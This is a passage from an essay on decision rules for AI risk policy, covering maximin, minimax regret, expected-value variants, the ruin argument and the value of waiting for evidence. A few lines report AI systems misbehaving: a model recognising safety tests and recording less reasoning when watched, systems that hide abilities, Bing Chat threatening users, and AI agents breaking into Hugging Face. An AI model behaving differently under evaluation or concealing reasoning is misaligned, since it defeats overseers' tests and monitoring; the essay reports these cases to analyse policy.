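To use expected value, she has to put a probability on each state. Suppose she gives 80% to "no danger", 15% to "safeguards suffice" and 5% to "only halting works". Safeguards are worth 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 34. Continuing is worth −120 and halting is worth 0, so she requires safeguards. If she moves five percentage points from "no danger" to "only halting works", the value of safeguards drops to −20.5 and she halts. With the middle probability fixed at 15%, she switches to halting when the chance that only halting works reaches about 8.1%. Few people could say with confidence whether that chance is above or below 8.1%, which explains the appeal of a rule that needs no probabilities.

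Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice in this table, but they don't always. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody is sure why. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save it, some think it will recover anyway, and some think it will die whatever anyone does. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals. The worst result is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so under maximin people should leave the lake alone. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so under minimax regret they should add it.

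Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst result. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. They have the better case here, since people who follow maximin give up a chance to save the lake because of a possibility in which it would die anyway.

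### Adding a row to the table

The table leaves out the danger that a halt would let a reckless rival cause the catastrophe. If we add a state in which a halt would have this effect, with continuing worth 100, safeguards 90 and a halt −1,000, every option has a worst result of −1,000, so maximin produces a three-way tie. The largest regret for a halt rises from 100 to 1,100, while the largest regret for safeguards stays at 1,000, so under minimax regret the official now chooses safeguards. She also chooses safeguards if she breaks the maximin tie by comparing the second-worst results.

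She kept the same rules and learned nothing about how likely the states were. The verdicts changed because she added a row for a reckless rival, and they would have changed in the same way if the chance of such a rival were one in a trillion. Expected value is less sensitive to adding an unlikely state. If the chance that only halting works is 10%, and she subtracts the probability of a reckless rival from that of "no danger", safeguards become better than a halt only when the chance of a reckless rival exceeds about 2%.

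Maximin gives an even stranger result if we leave out the rival and add a state in which the catastrophe happens whatever the government does. Precautions only make things slightly worse in that state, where continuing is worth −1,000, safeguards −1,010 and a halt −1,100. Under maximin, the official should now let the companies continue, for the same reason that Hansson would leave the lake alone.

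She could instead treat every state as equally likely, which is known as the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this principle "essentially arbitrary", and the table shows why. A halt comes out best with the original three states, but safeguards come out best if she adds the reckless rival, or if she instead splits "no danger" into eleven states, one for each of eleven reasons why AI might be safe.

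Minimax regret also depends on which options are listed. In the four-state example that includes the rival, the official chose safeguards. Suppose an adviser then proposes a scheme that would be worth 150 in the state where safeguards fail and −2,000 in every other state. She would never adopt it, but it raises the best result available in that one state, so the largest regret for safeguards rises to 1,150. The largest regret for a halt is still 1,100, so she now chooses a halt because of a scheme she rejects. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) describes the standard consistency requirement that this violates, which is that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed from the list.

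People who use these rules therefore have to argue about which possibilities to take seriously, and that choice can matter as much as the choice of rule. Steel's demand for consistency implies that an official who includes the possibility that only halting works must judge the possibility of a reckless rival by the same standard of evidence. If she leaves the rival out, she in effect treats its probability as zero, even though she chose a rule meant to spare her from estimating probabilities.

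### When is maximin reasonable?

Hardly anyone defends maximin for every decision. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, people who follow maximin take the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid a possible loss of one point. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defends the rule only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice:

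- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Sunstein quotes an illustration from Gardiner in which one option will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, which people do because they can spare the premium but couldn't bear the loss.

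AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since informed people's estimates differ by factors of hundreds. But people may still know enough to choose. In the original table, with the middle probability at 15%, someone who is confident there is less than a 5% chance that only halting works can choose safeguards without knowing whether that chance is 1% or 4%.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but for maximin to fit, the minimum it guarantees must also be acceptable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A halt guarantees 0 in the original table, but if a reckless rival is a realistic possibility, the worst outcome of a halt is a catastrophe.

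More damaging break-ins by AI agents are clearly realistic, but extinction requires further steps that nobody has observed. Gardiner doesn't demand proof, so a supporter of the principle can argue that extinction is realistic too, but the argument has to address those steps.

The condition about gains is the hardest for a halt to meet. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it because the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disagrees, since much higher energy prices could push many people into poverty. For AI, the forgone gains might include cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year, and those people care a lot about being cured. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. His reading is persuasive when the gain is money, but less so when the gain is people's lives,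 because a catastrophe would also take lives.

Gardiner's principle works better for choosing between safeguards and continuing, if we leave out the state in which only halting works. Safeguards guarantee at least 80, and going without them could gain at most another 20. An official can reasonably care little about that 20 when she might get −1,000 instead. The principle therefore gives good support to safeguards that sacrifice little and would probably work, but much weaker support to a halt.

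*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule can capture what cautious people do, and offers a few practices from navigation instead. That may be true of caution in general, but an official still has to choose between safeguards and a halt.

### Sunstein's limited defence

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) wrote that the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to leave people worse off, though he found it attractive in some circumstances. In a later article, he explains when officials who can't assign probabilities might still use it. He says they should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding the worst case. He thinks they can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities.

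For example, suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another could yield 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it's a minor nuisance. Similarly, if a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, a government that banned it to avoid the loss would be making a mistake.

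Economists have objected that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the outcomes have probabilities. Milton Friedman and others made that assumption because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event when they make choices. Sunstein answers that we could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. We could likewise infer a probability from an official's decision about AI, but it may be no better founded than the dogs'.

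He accepts, though, that officials are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. More often they know the range a probability falls in, and the objection about risk aversion then regains some force. If a disaster has a chance of between 0.02% and 0.05%, officials who follow maximin must try to eliminate it whatever else they sacrifice. They can also run out of money. A society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and a thousand lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely, might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the 90% likely disasters.

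Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe are reasonable when its probability is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he gives AI as an example. If people take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That attitude is sensible for a few unnecessary safety tests but too relaxed for a halt, which could delay cures for years or hand the lead to a reckless rival. His own warnings about the drawbacks and new risks of precautions give him reason to be more careful.

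### Tokson's maximin for AI

Tokson, with fewer reservations, argues that policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds. He calls AI a prime example and describes California's bill on frontier models, which would have required basic safety measures, as a small step in the right direction.

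But maximin doesn't support small steps. In the original table, safeguards might fail, so their worst result is the same as that of continuing, and an official who follows maximin has no reason to prefer them. Under maximin, cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% is no improvement, because extinction is still possible. Only a measure that rules out the worst case counts as an improvement, and a safety test can't do that.

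Tokson's reasons fit expected value better than maximin. He wants regulation that reduces the risk of catastrophe, and he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if AI's benefits probably outweigh its harms. Both claims depend on probabilities, which maximin ignores. Expected value also gives him a stronger case for a bill like California's, because he doesn't need to show that safeguards would prevent every catastrophe. In the table, safeguards are better than continuing whenever the chance that they are both needed and sufficient is above about 1%.

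### The worst expected value in a range

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses the information in a range of probabilities without treating any one of them as correct. Under *maxmin expected utility*, an official calculates each option's expected value at every probability she takes seriously, notes the lowest result for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. ("Utility" here means the value that the table assigns to each result.)

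With the original three states, fix the probability that safeguards suffice at 15%, and call the probability that only halting works r. That leaves 0.85 − r for "no danger". The expected value of safeguards is then:

90 × (0.85 − r) + 80 × 0.15 − 1,000 × r = 88.5 − 1,090r

The expected value of continuing is −65 − 1,100r by the same method, and a halt is always worth 0.

| Chance that only halting works | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
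|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −76 | 77.6 | 0 |
| 5% | −120 | 34 | 0 |
| 10% | −175 | −20.5 | 0 |

If her range for r is 1% to 5%, the lowest expected values are −120 for continuing, 34 for safeguards and 0 for a halt, so she requires safeguards. If her range is 1% to 10%, the lowest value for safeguards is −20.5, so she halts.

Stewart notes that this rule includes two others as extreme cases. It becomes maximin if the official allows every possible probability, and ordinary expected value if she allows only one. Between these extremes, she can adjust her caution to how much she knows, which is better than having to choose between assuming she knows nothing and claiming more precision than she has.

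A weakness of the rule is that the choice here depends entirely on the top of the range. Whether the bottom is 1% or one in a billion makes no difference. An official who gets estimates below 5% from nine experts would require safeguards, but if a tenth says 10% and she extends her range to include his estimate, she would choose a halt. She therefore needs a better reason to include it than that he is an expert. She must also apply the rule to the risks of halting. If there is a chance of up to 5% that a halt lets a reckless rival cause the catastrophe, the lowest value of a halt is −50, so she should choose safeguards even with r as high as 10%.

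People who follow maxmin expected utility can also choose something that isn't best at any probability in their range. If the woman who refused two bets on the rain could take only one of them, she would still refuse both, though at every probability in her range at least one is worth taking. Stewart describes a two-step rule that fixes this. Under this rule, the woman first discards any option that isn't best at any probability in her range, and then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. She would discard the option of refusing both and take the bet on dry weather, because its worst expected loss is £5, compared with £7.50 for the other bet. In the AI example, the two-step rule always rules out continuing, and the results for the other two options are the same as before.

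### Caution with known probabilities

An official can also be cautious when she does have probabilities. Under *risk-weighted expected utility*, people may give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. Buchak (2019) applies this theory to climate policy in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. A student might have to choose between a 99% chance of a legal career worth 1 and a 10% chance of a musical career worth 10. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 rather than 0.99, but Buchak thinks the student can reasonably choose law because she has only one life in which to try.

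One way to be cautious is to begin with an option's worst result, then add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. At 80%, 15% and 5%, the value of safeguards becomes:

−1,000 + 0.95² × 1,080 + 0.80² × 10 = −18.9

A halt is still worth 0, so this cautious official switches from safeguards to a halt when the chance that only halting works reaches about 4.1%, rather than the 8.1% required under ordinary expected value. Unlike maximin, the theory still takes account of benefits and probabilities, so a large enough benefit could change her mind. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of risk aversion is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities.

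Squaring is one of many possible weightings, and Buchak thinks reasonable people differ about how cautious to be. She says that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She has in mind future people who will have to live with a changed climate. The assumption is harder to apply to AI, because some of the people affected are dying now, and many of them would take a risk for a cure. If a halt could also lead to catastrophe, a cautious official must give that outcome extra weight too.

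### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would reject most of this weighing when the danger is ruin, an irreversible loss such as human extinction. A gambler who loses his entire fortune can't keep playing to win it back. Taleb and his colleagues want officials to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms that people can recover from, and to reserve the precautionary principle for harms that could spread through a whole system and end it.

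Part of their argument is about repetition. If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after n exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000, and 99% after about 46,000. Someone who accepts the risk once because it is tiny has the same reason to accept it every time. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, a plain-language defence of their view, compares someone who keeps accepting such risks to a man who keeps jumping off a two-storey building. He may survive the first jump, but he'll die if he goes on long enough. The article argues that the proactionary principle would commit us to ruin for the same reason.

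Anyone who judges AI projects one at a time can miss how the risks accumulate. If every new generation of frontier models carried an independent 1% chance of extinction, the cumulative risk would pass 50% after 69 generations. An official who approved each generation because a 99% chance of survival looked safe would be making a terrible mistake.

But the argument depends on the exposures continuing at a similar level of risk. A single training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin carries only that risk, even if we can imagine many more runs. An official who caps the combined risk at 1% can approve about 100 such runs and then stop. The risk might also fall as people learn. If the first generation carried a 1% risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2%.

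The exposures may not be independent either. Repetition makes ruin nearly certain only if the danger is real and keeps returning. Suppose an official thinks there's a 10% chance that frontier models are dangerous, with a 1% risk of extinction per generation, and a 90% chance that they are harmless. As companies build more generations, the probability of extinction approaches 10%, not 100%. Each generation that people survive is also some evidence that the models are harmless.

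Humanity would still face other extinction risks if it stopped developing AI. If those risks added up to 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 63% chance of going extinct within 1,000 years. If superintelligence could remove them, the ruin argument would support building it eventually as well as being careful now.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite and outweighs any finite gain, however unlikely the ruin is. This would make the number of exposures irrelevant, since even one would be too many. It would also bring back the problem of Pascal's mugging. If every option carries some chance of ruin, they all have infinite expected harm, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected harms. We could instead choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but for that we would need the probabilities, which the argument was supposed to make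 unnecessary. It is also doubtful that the harm is infinite. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years, extinction would mean losing those million years, which is a vast but finite loss.

### Is precaution incoherent as a decision rule?

Martin Peterson's impossibility theorem is an objection to any rule that gives special priority to avoiding catastrophe. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the precautionary principle, and he works with rough comparisons of likelihood rather than exact probabilities. The better known of his two proofs concerns four conditions, which Thomas Boyer-Kassem sets out in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*:

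- *Precaution*: If one policy is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the safer one, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- *Archimedes*: If a policy becomes more likely to have a decent outcome and less likely to have an excellent one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for this.
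- *Dominance*: If a policy turns out at least as well as another in every state, people don't prefer the other one.
- *Total order*: People can rank all the policies, and their preferences don't go round in circles.

Peterson proves that nobody can satisfy all four. He thinks the last three are reasonable, so he gives up precaution as a decision rule.

An example shows how Archimedes and Precaution conflict. An excellent outcome is worth 100, a decent one 0 and a fatal one −1,000. Plan A has an 80% chance of the excellent outcome, 10% of the decent one and 10% of the fatal one. Plan B's chances are 30%, 65% and 5%. Both have an expected value of −20, so for someone who goes by expected value, the plans are equally good. B's smaller chance of disaster exactly makes up for its smaller chance of excellence, which is the kind of balance Archimedes requires. But A is twice as likely to be fatal,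 so by Precaution B is better than A, not equally good.

One of Boyer-Kassem's three replies is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas people often need precaution most when they don't have one. For example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the effects of refrigerants. Peterson's proof would then not count against the principle in the cases of ignorance for which some of its defenders want it.

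He also objects that Peterson's version of Precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each policy. Suppose a repair team has to fix a leaking reactor. One method has a single fatal scenario, with a 20% chance. Another has six, with a chance of about 5% each, or 30% in total. Under Peterson's version, people should prefer the second method because 5% is less than 20%, but any sensible advocate of precaution would prefer the first.

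His most important reply is that Archimedes contradicts the idea behind precaution. Many people who call some outcomes fatal mean that ordinary benefits can't compensate for them, so they would deny that a better chance of an excellent outcome could ever make up for a higher chance of a fatal one. If they are right, the theorem shows only that they can't also accept Archimedes.

Stewart answers these replies by proving a similar result from weaker assumptions. His version of Precaution applies only when each policy has exactly one fatal outcome, so the reactor example doesn't affect it. He drops Dominance and Total order, so people don't have to rank every outcome against every other. He also reduces Archimedes to the claim that, for at least one pair of policies with the same possible outcomes, it would be acceptable to choose the one that is sufficiently more likely to be fatal. Outcomes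 can also be vague or provisional, though he doubts that precaution could guide anyone who had no idea what the outcomes might be.

The conflict then follows almost immediately, because precaution never permits choosing the more dangerous policy in such cases and the weakened Archimedes sometimes does. Stewart's result makes it harder to avoid this conflict by refusing to compare outcomes, but it still doesn't show that precaution contradicts itself. People can consistently give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe if they reject every such trade-off.

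Giving absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe is a demanding position to hold about AI. Suppose someone who holds it thinks that the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of catastrophe is large enough to matter, and that neither chance is negligible. She must then reject a policy that raises the chance from 1% to 2%, even if it would almost certainly cure every disease. If she would accept the extra risk for a large enough benefit, she has given up absolute priority and needs a rule that allows trade-offs. Maxmin expected utility and Buchak's theory both allow them, and she can still treat a catastrophe as far worse than the loss of a cure under either one.

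## Should one wait for more evidence?

An official could put off the decision until she knows more, instead of choosing a decision rule. People on opposite sides of the debate about AI recommend waiting for evidence but mean opposite things by it, so the advice is less neutral than it sounds.

### Waiting to regulate and waiting to build

Suppose a cook finds some wild mushrooms she can't identify. She could wait for evidence by putting them in tonight's soup and changing the recipe if a customer falls ill, or by leaving them in the fridge until an expert has looked at them.

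Critics of AI regulation usually want governments to let companies go on building and to regulate only if serious harm appears. Supporters of a halt want companies to wait for good evidence of safety before building stronger systems, while researchers go on testing the existing ones. Delaying regulation exposes people to a possible danger in the meantime, whereas a halt makes them wait longer for possible cures.

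Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers the atomic bomb as a model for dealing with warnings about AI. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and the first test went ahead in 1945. The article uses this story to demand strong evidence from people who fear a catastrophe, but the physicists investigated the danger before they tested a bomb. They also kept developing the bomb in the meantime, so the story doesn't support a halt to all research either. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, and how long to look for one remains an open question.

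### What evidence is worth

In 1967, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who sees a test result can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so on average she can't lose by looking. If some result would lead her to a better choice, she gains. Write V(a, e) for the expected value of action a once she has seen evidence e. Then:

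average over e of [the highest V(a, e)] ≥ the highest [average over e of V(a, e)]

On the left, she looks at the evidence first and picks the best action for each result, while on the right she picks one action and sticks to it whatever the evidence shows. The theorem is about averages, so a particular result can still mislead her.

Good's proof assumes that learning takes no time, money or other resources, and that the decision-maker still has all her options afterwards. It also assumes that she'll interpret the evidence correctly. An official who panics at every incident report, for example, might make better decisions if she received fewer of them.

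An example with invented numbers shows how much a test can add. A company has built a system that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Deploying it is worth 100 if it's safe and −1,000 if it's dangerous, and holding it back is worth 0. The expected value of deploying it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so without further evidence the company should hold it back.

Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous systems but also fails 20% of safe ones. The company deploys the system only if it passes.

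| What happens | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and passes | 72% | 100 | 72 |
| Safe but fails | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous but passes | 1% | −1,000 | −10 |
| Dangerous and fails | 9% | 0 | 0 |

The total is 62, compared with 0 for holding the system back without a test, so the company should run the test unless the delay and the testing together cost more than 62.

The test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Deploying is worthwhile when the probability of danger is below about 9%. Someone who starts at 1% would deploy even if the system failed the test, because failure raises the estimate only to about 4%. Someone who starts at 60% would hold the system back even if it passed, because a pass lowers the estimate only to about 16%. This test can help only people who start between about 2% and 44%. It's fair to ask anyone who wants to wait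 for evidence which result would change their decision.

A test also loses value if dangerous systems can recognise it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing its safety. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading that reasoning. If every dangerous system recognised the test half the time and then behaved well, the test would catch 45% of dangerous systems instead of 90%, and its value would fall from 62 to 17. If it caught fewer than 28%, a pass wouldn't justify deployment. Delay is worth more if researchers use it to improve the tests.

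### Evidence that arrives too late

If the company can learn whether the system is dangerous only by deploying it, and the harm is irreversible, the gain from testing disappears, because the company would learn the truth too late to prevent the harm. Its choice is again between −10 and 0.

Waiting to regulate makes more sense when the harm starts small. Suppose that, if the deployed system is dangerous, the government has some chance of stopping it after a tenth of the damage, which limits the loss to 100. If that chance is w, deploying first is worth:

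0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × [100w + 1,000 × (1 − w)] = 90w − 10

This is better than holding the system back if w is above about 11%, but better than testing first only if w is above 80%. If the delay from testing first lowers the payoff by 10, the 80% threshold falls to about 69%.

Much of the disagreement about waiting is about w, the chance of detecting a harm and correcting it in time. Regulators could probably spot a wave of AI-assisted fraud early, change the rules and compensate victims, so w is high. For a system that hides its abilities until people can't stop it, w is close to zero. A government can sensibly wait for evidence of AI-assisted fraud before regulating it, while regulating to prevent the hidden danger without waiting for evidence.

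A record of safe use is also weaker evidence than it seems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that *Challenger* had flown nine times successfully before it exploded. If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight was right, there was a 91% chance of nine successful flights in a row. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, the chance was almost 100%. So the nine flights were little help in choosing between two estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

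Some people expect an accident to supply the evidence that testing can't. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead humanity to ban dangerous AI. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, partly agrees in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, but she is uncomfortable with the idea. The accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban, but not so bad that nobody survived to impose it. And a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims merely as a means to protect others.

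There might never be an accident that provides useful evidence. Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, which lead to one abrupt catastrophe, and *accumulative* risks, which gradually weaken connected systems until a shock brings them down. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual problems didn't lead to stricter rules. If hospitals, power companies and armies all came to rely on AI in this way, we might learn very little from the absence of accidents about how fragile they had become.

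### Keeping options open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when people expect to learn more, an action they can't undo has a hidden disadvantage. By acting now, they give up the chance to use what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*.

Suppose a town can flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. There's a 50% chance that a plant in the valley will provide a drug worth 100, and a 50% chance that the plant is useless. Preserving the valley forever is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares only that with building now will build. This comparison wrongly leaves out the option of deciding in a year, when botanists will know whether the plant is useful. If the town waits, half the time it will keep the valley and get 100, and half the time it will build and get 60. Waiting is therefore worth 80 on average,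 minus what the town loses by going a year without the dam.

Supporters of a pause can make the same argument about AI. A company that holds a model back now can still release it next year, but it can't take back a model that anyone has been free to download. Christiano relies partly on the same idea when he calls for slowing down now, since he wants society to be able to slow down later, when it matters most.

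A pause preserves options only if people can resume development afterwards. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks they almost certainly could. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people probably won't forget about AI if it is as useful as its enthusiasts believe. By contrast, wolajacy expects a pause to end in an AI winter.

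In the testing example, suppose the system has only a 5% chance of being dangerous. Deploying it now is then worth 45, and testing it first is worth 71. Deploying now would be the better choice only if the chance that a company that stopped for the test would never resume were above about 37%. So Grace doesn't need to be sure that development would restart. But if the chance of danger were 2%, this test couldn't improve the decision, so any chance of a permanent halt would count against stopping for it.

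Expecting to learn more can also be a reason for less precaution now. Suppose a town can build a flood wall for 10, and there is a 50% chance that the river will eventually cause damage of 30. If the town will never learn more, it should build the wall, because the expected damage of 15 exceeds the wall's cost. If surveyors can find out next year whether the river is dangerous, and no flood will come before then, the town should wait and build only if necessary, which lowers its expected cost from 10 to 5.

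In 2000, the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied which of two opposing effects is stronger when people can adjust their precautions gradually. In their model, people consume something that may cause harm, learn more about the harm, and then decide how much more to consume. The harm depends on the total amount consumed. Consuming less now lets people consume more later if the harm proves small. But they can also cut back later if it proves large, which makes consuming now less risky.

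With the utility functions economists commonly use, the prospect of learning more can justify either more or less precaution now, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It justifies more precaution if each doubling of consumption makes people better off by more than the last one did, and less if each doubling helps less than the last. If each doubling helps equally, the prospect of learning makes no difference. Irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution.

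Given Gollier, Jullien and Treich's result, supporters of the precautionary principle should not claim that uncertainty always favours acting early. People in rich countries probably gain less from each doubling of consumption than from the one before, so the prospect of learning more might favour less precaution now against harms that they can limit later. This argument applies poorly to a loss of control over AI, because cutting back later might be impossible.

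### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma", according to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*. Policymakers can't always wait for perfect evidence, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it, but acting on too little evidence is also risky.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should adopt "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They wanted researchers to classify the risks and study how much AI adds to each, compared with existing technology. They also wanted a list of possible policies and a plan for matching them to circumstances.

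There is a good case for waiting. Those who benefit from a strict law will fight to keep it, so a mistake may last for decades. A law aimed at the wrong thing can also make people less safe. If a government restricted only models trained with huge amounts of computing power, and developers then learned to build equally dangerous ones with less, the law would burden some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Legislators who had waited to learn what made models dangerous could have written a better law.

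Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they think policymakers who rely on whatever evidence already exists will neglect some dangers. Companies decide what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also much harder to measure than others. A model trained not to insult a group of people, for example, may still associate the group with unflattering words, which is harder to detect.

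Lawyers may advise companies not to look too closely for risks in their products. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help someone win a lawsuit against the company. A government that waits for evidence of danger before acting may therefore be relying on documents that companies have good reason not to write.

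Casper and colleagues also compare demands for evidence about AI with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They point out that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 proposal had industry ties that it didn't disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. The website later added a note that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The proposal should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong. Some people who warn about AI work for AI companies, and we shouldn't dismiss their arguments for that reason either.

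The most useful part of their paper distinguishes two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registers of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the UK had adopted one.

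This is more convincing than demanding proof before any regulation, and it follows Good's reasoning. If reports cost little and might lead to better decisions, governments should ask for them. Critics object that reporting rules would lead to strict ones. Casper and colleagues answer that lawmakers would tighten the rules only if the new information persuaded them to. That's mostly right, since there would be little point in collecting information that couldn't change anyone's mind. But they go too far in calling the downside of registration practically negligible. A register of every frontier model would interest spies, and officials might treat complete paperwork as a sign that the models were safe.

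The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gave regulators no particular role in these measures. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) describes extinction as unlikely but still calls for Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially. People can support measures like these whether they expect the evidence to be alarming or reassuring.

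Events since 2024 have not settled whether waiting was wise. That year, some members of Congress opposed California's bill on frontier models, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Less than two years later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A critic of the bill can say that waiting worked, because nobody died and lawmakers now know more about what to regulate. A supporter can answer that lawmakers might have learned the same things sooner if reporting rules had been in place in 2024, and that the next incident could do much more harm.

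It also matters whose agreement a government waits for. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence. Scientists have strict rules about which arguments count, so they often reach the truth later than a careful individual could. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, but governments didn't adopt a climate treaty until 1992. Scientists' rules also protect us from many confident individuals who turn out to be wrong, and we tend to remember the ones who were right. Still, an official who follows Carnap's rule will count a piece of evidence without waiting for scientists to agree on it.

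### If the disputes won't end in time

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that the most important evidence will arrive in time. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that we can't expect the most basic disagreements about AI's future and safety to end before it's too late to change course. He thinks what we do over the next two to ten years will decide whether humanity survives, and that we should pause AI development now.

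If he's right about the timing, a government that waits for experts to agree before it regulates has in effect decided never to regulate. But his argument also makes a pause harder to end. If nobody can settle the disputes until smarter-than-human systems exist, a pause that lasts until they are settled would last forever. Supporters of a pause need to name weaker evidence that would be enough to end it. They might accept tests that models can't recognise as tests, or proof that a particular method of supervision keeps working as systems improve. Research could provide either without settling every dispute about AI.

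Irving says his 50% estimate is imprecise and meant to highlight how many basic questions are still open. Open questions don't justify an estimate near 50%, just as knowing nothing about volcanoes didn't justify the 5% guess about Yellowstone. His case for acting before the disputes are settled would still hold if the estimate were much lower, but his case for pausing now depends more heavily on the 50% figure.

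### Risks that add up

An official who doesn't mean to wait may still put off precautions indefinitely because each step seems too small to justify a precaution. In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that risks serious enough to trigger a precautionary principle typically build up over time. As with the argument from ruin, someone who considers one decision at a time can miss these risks.

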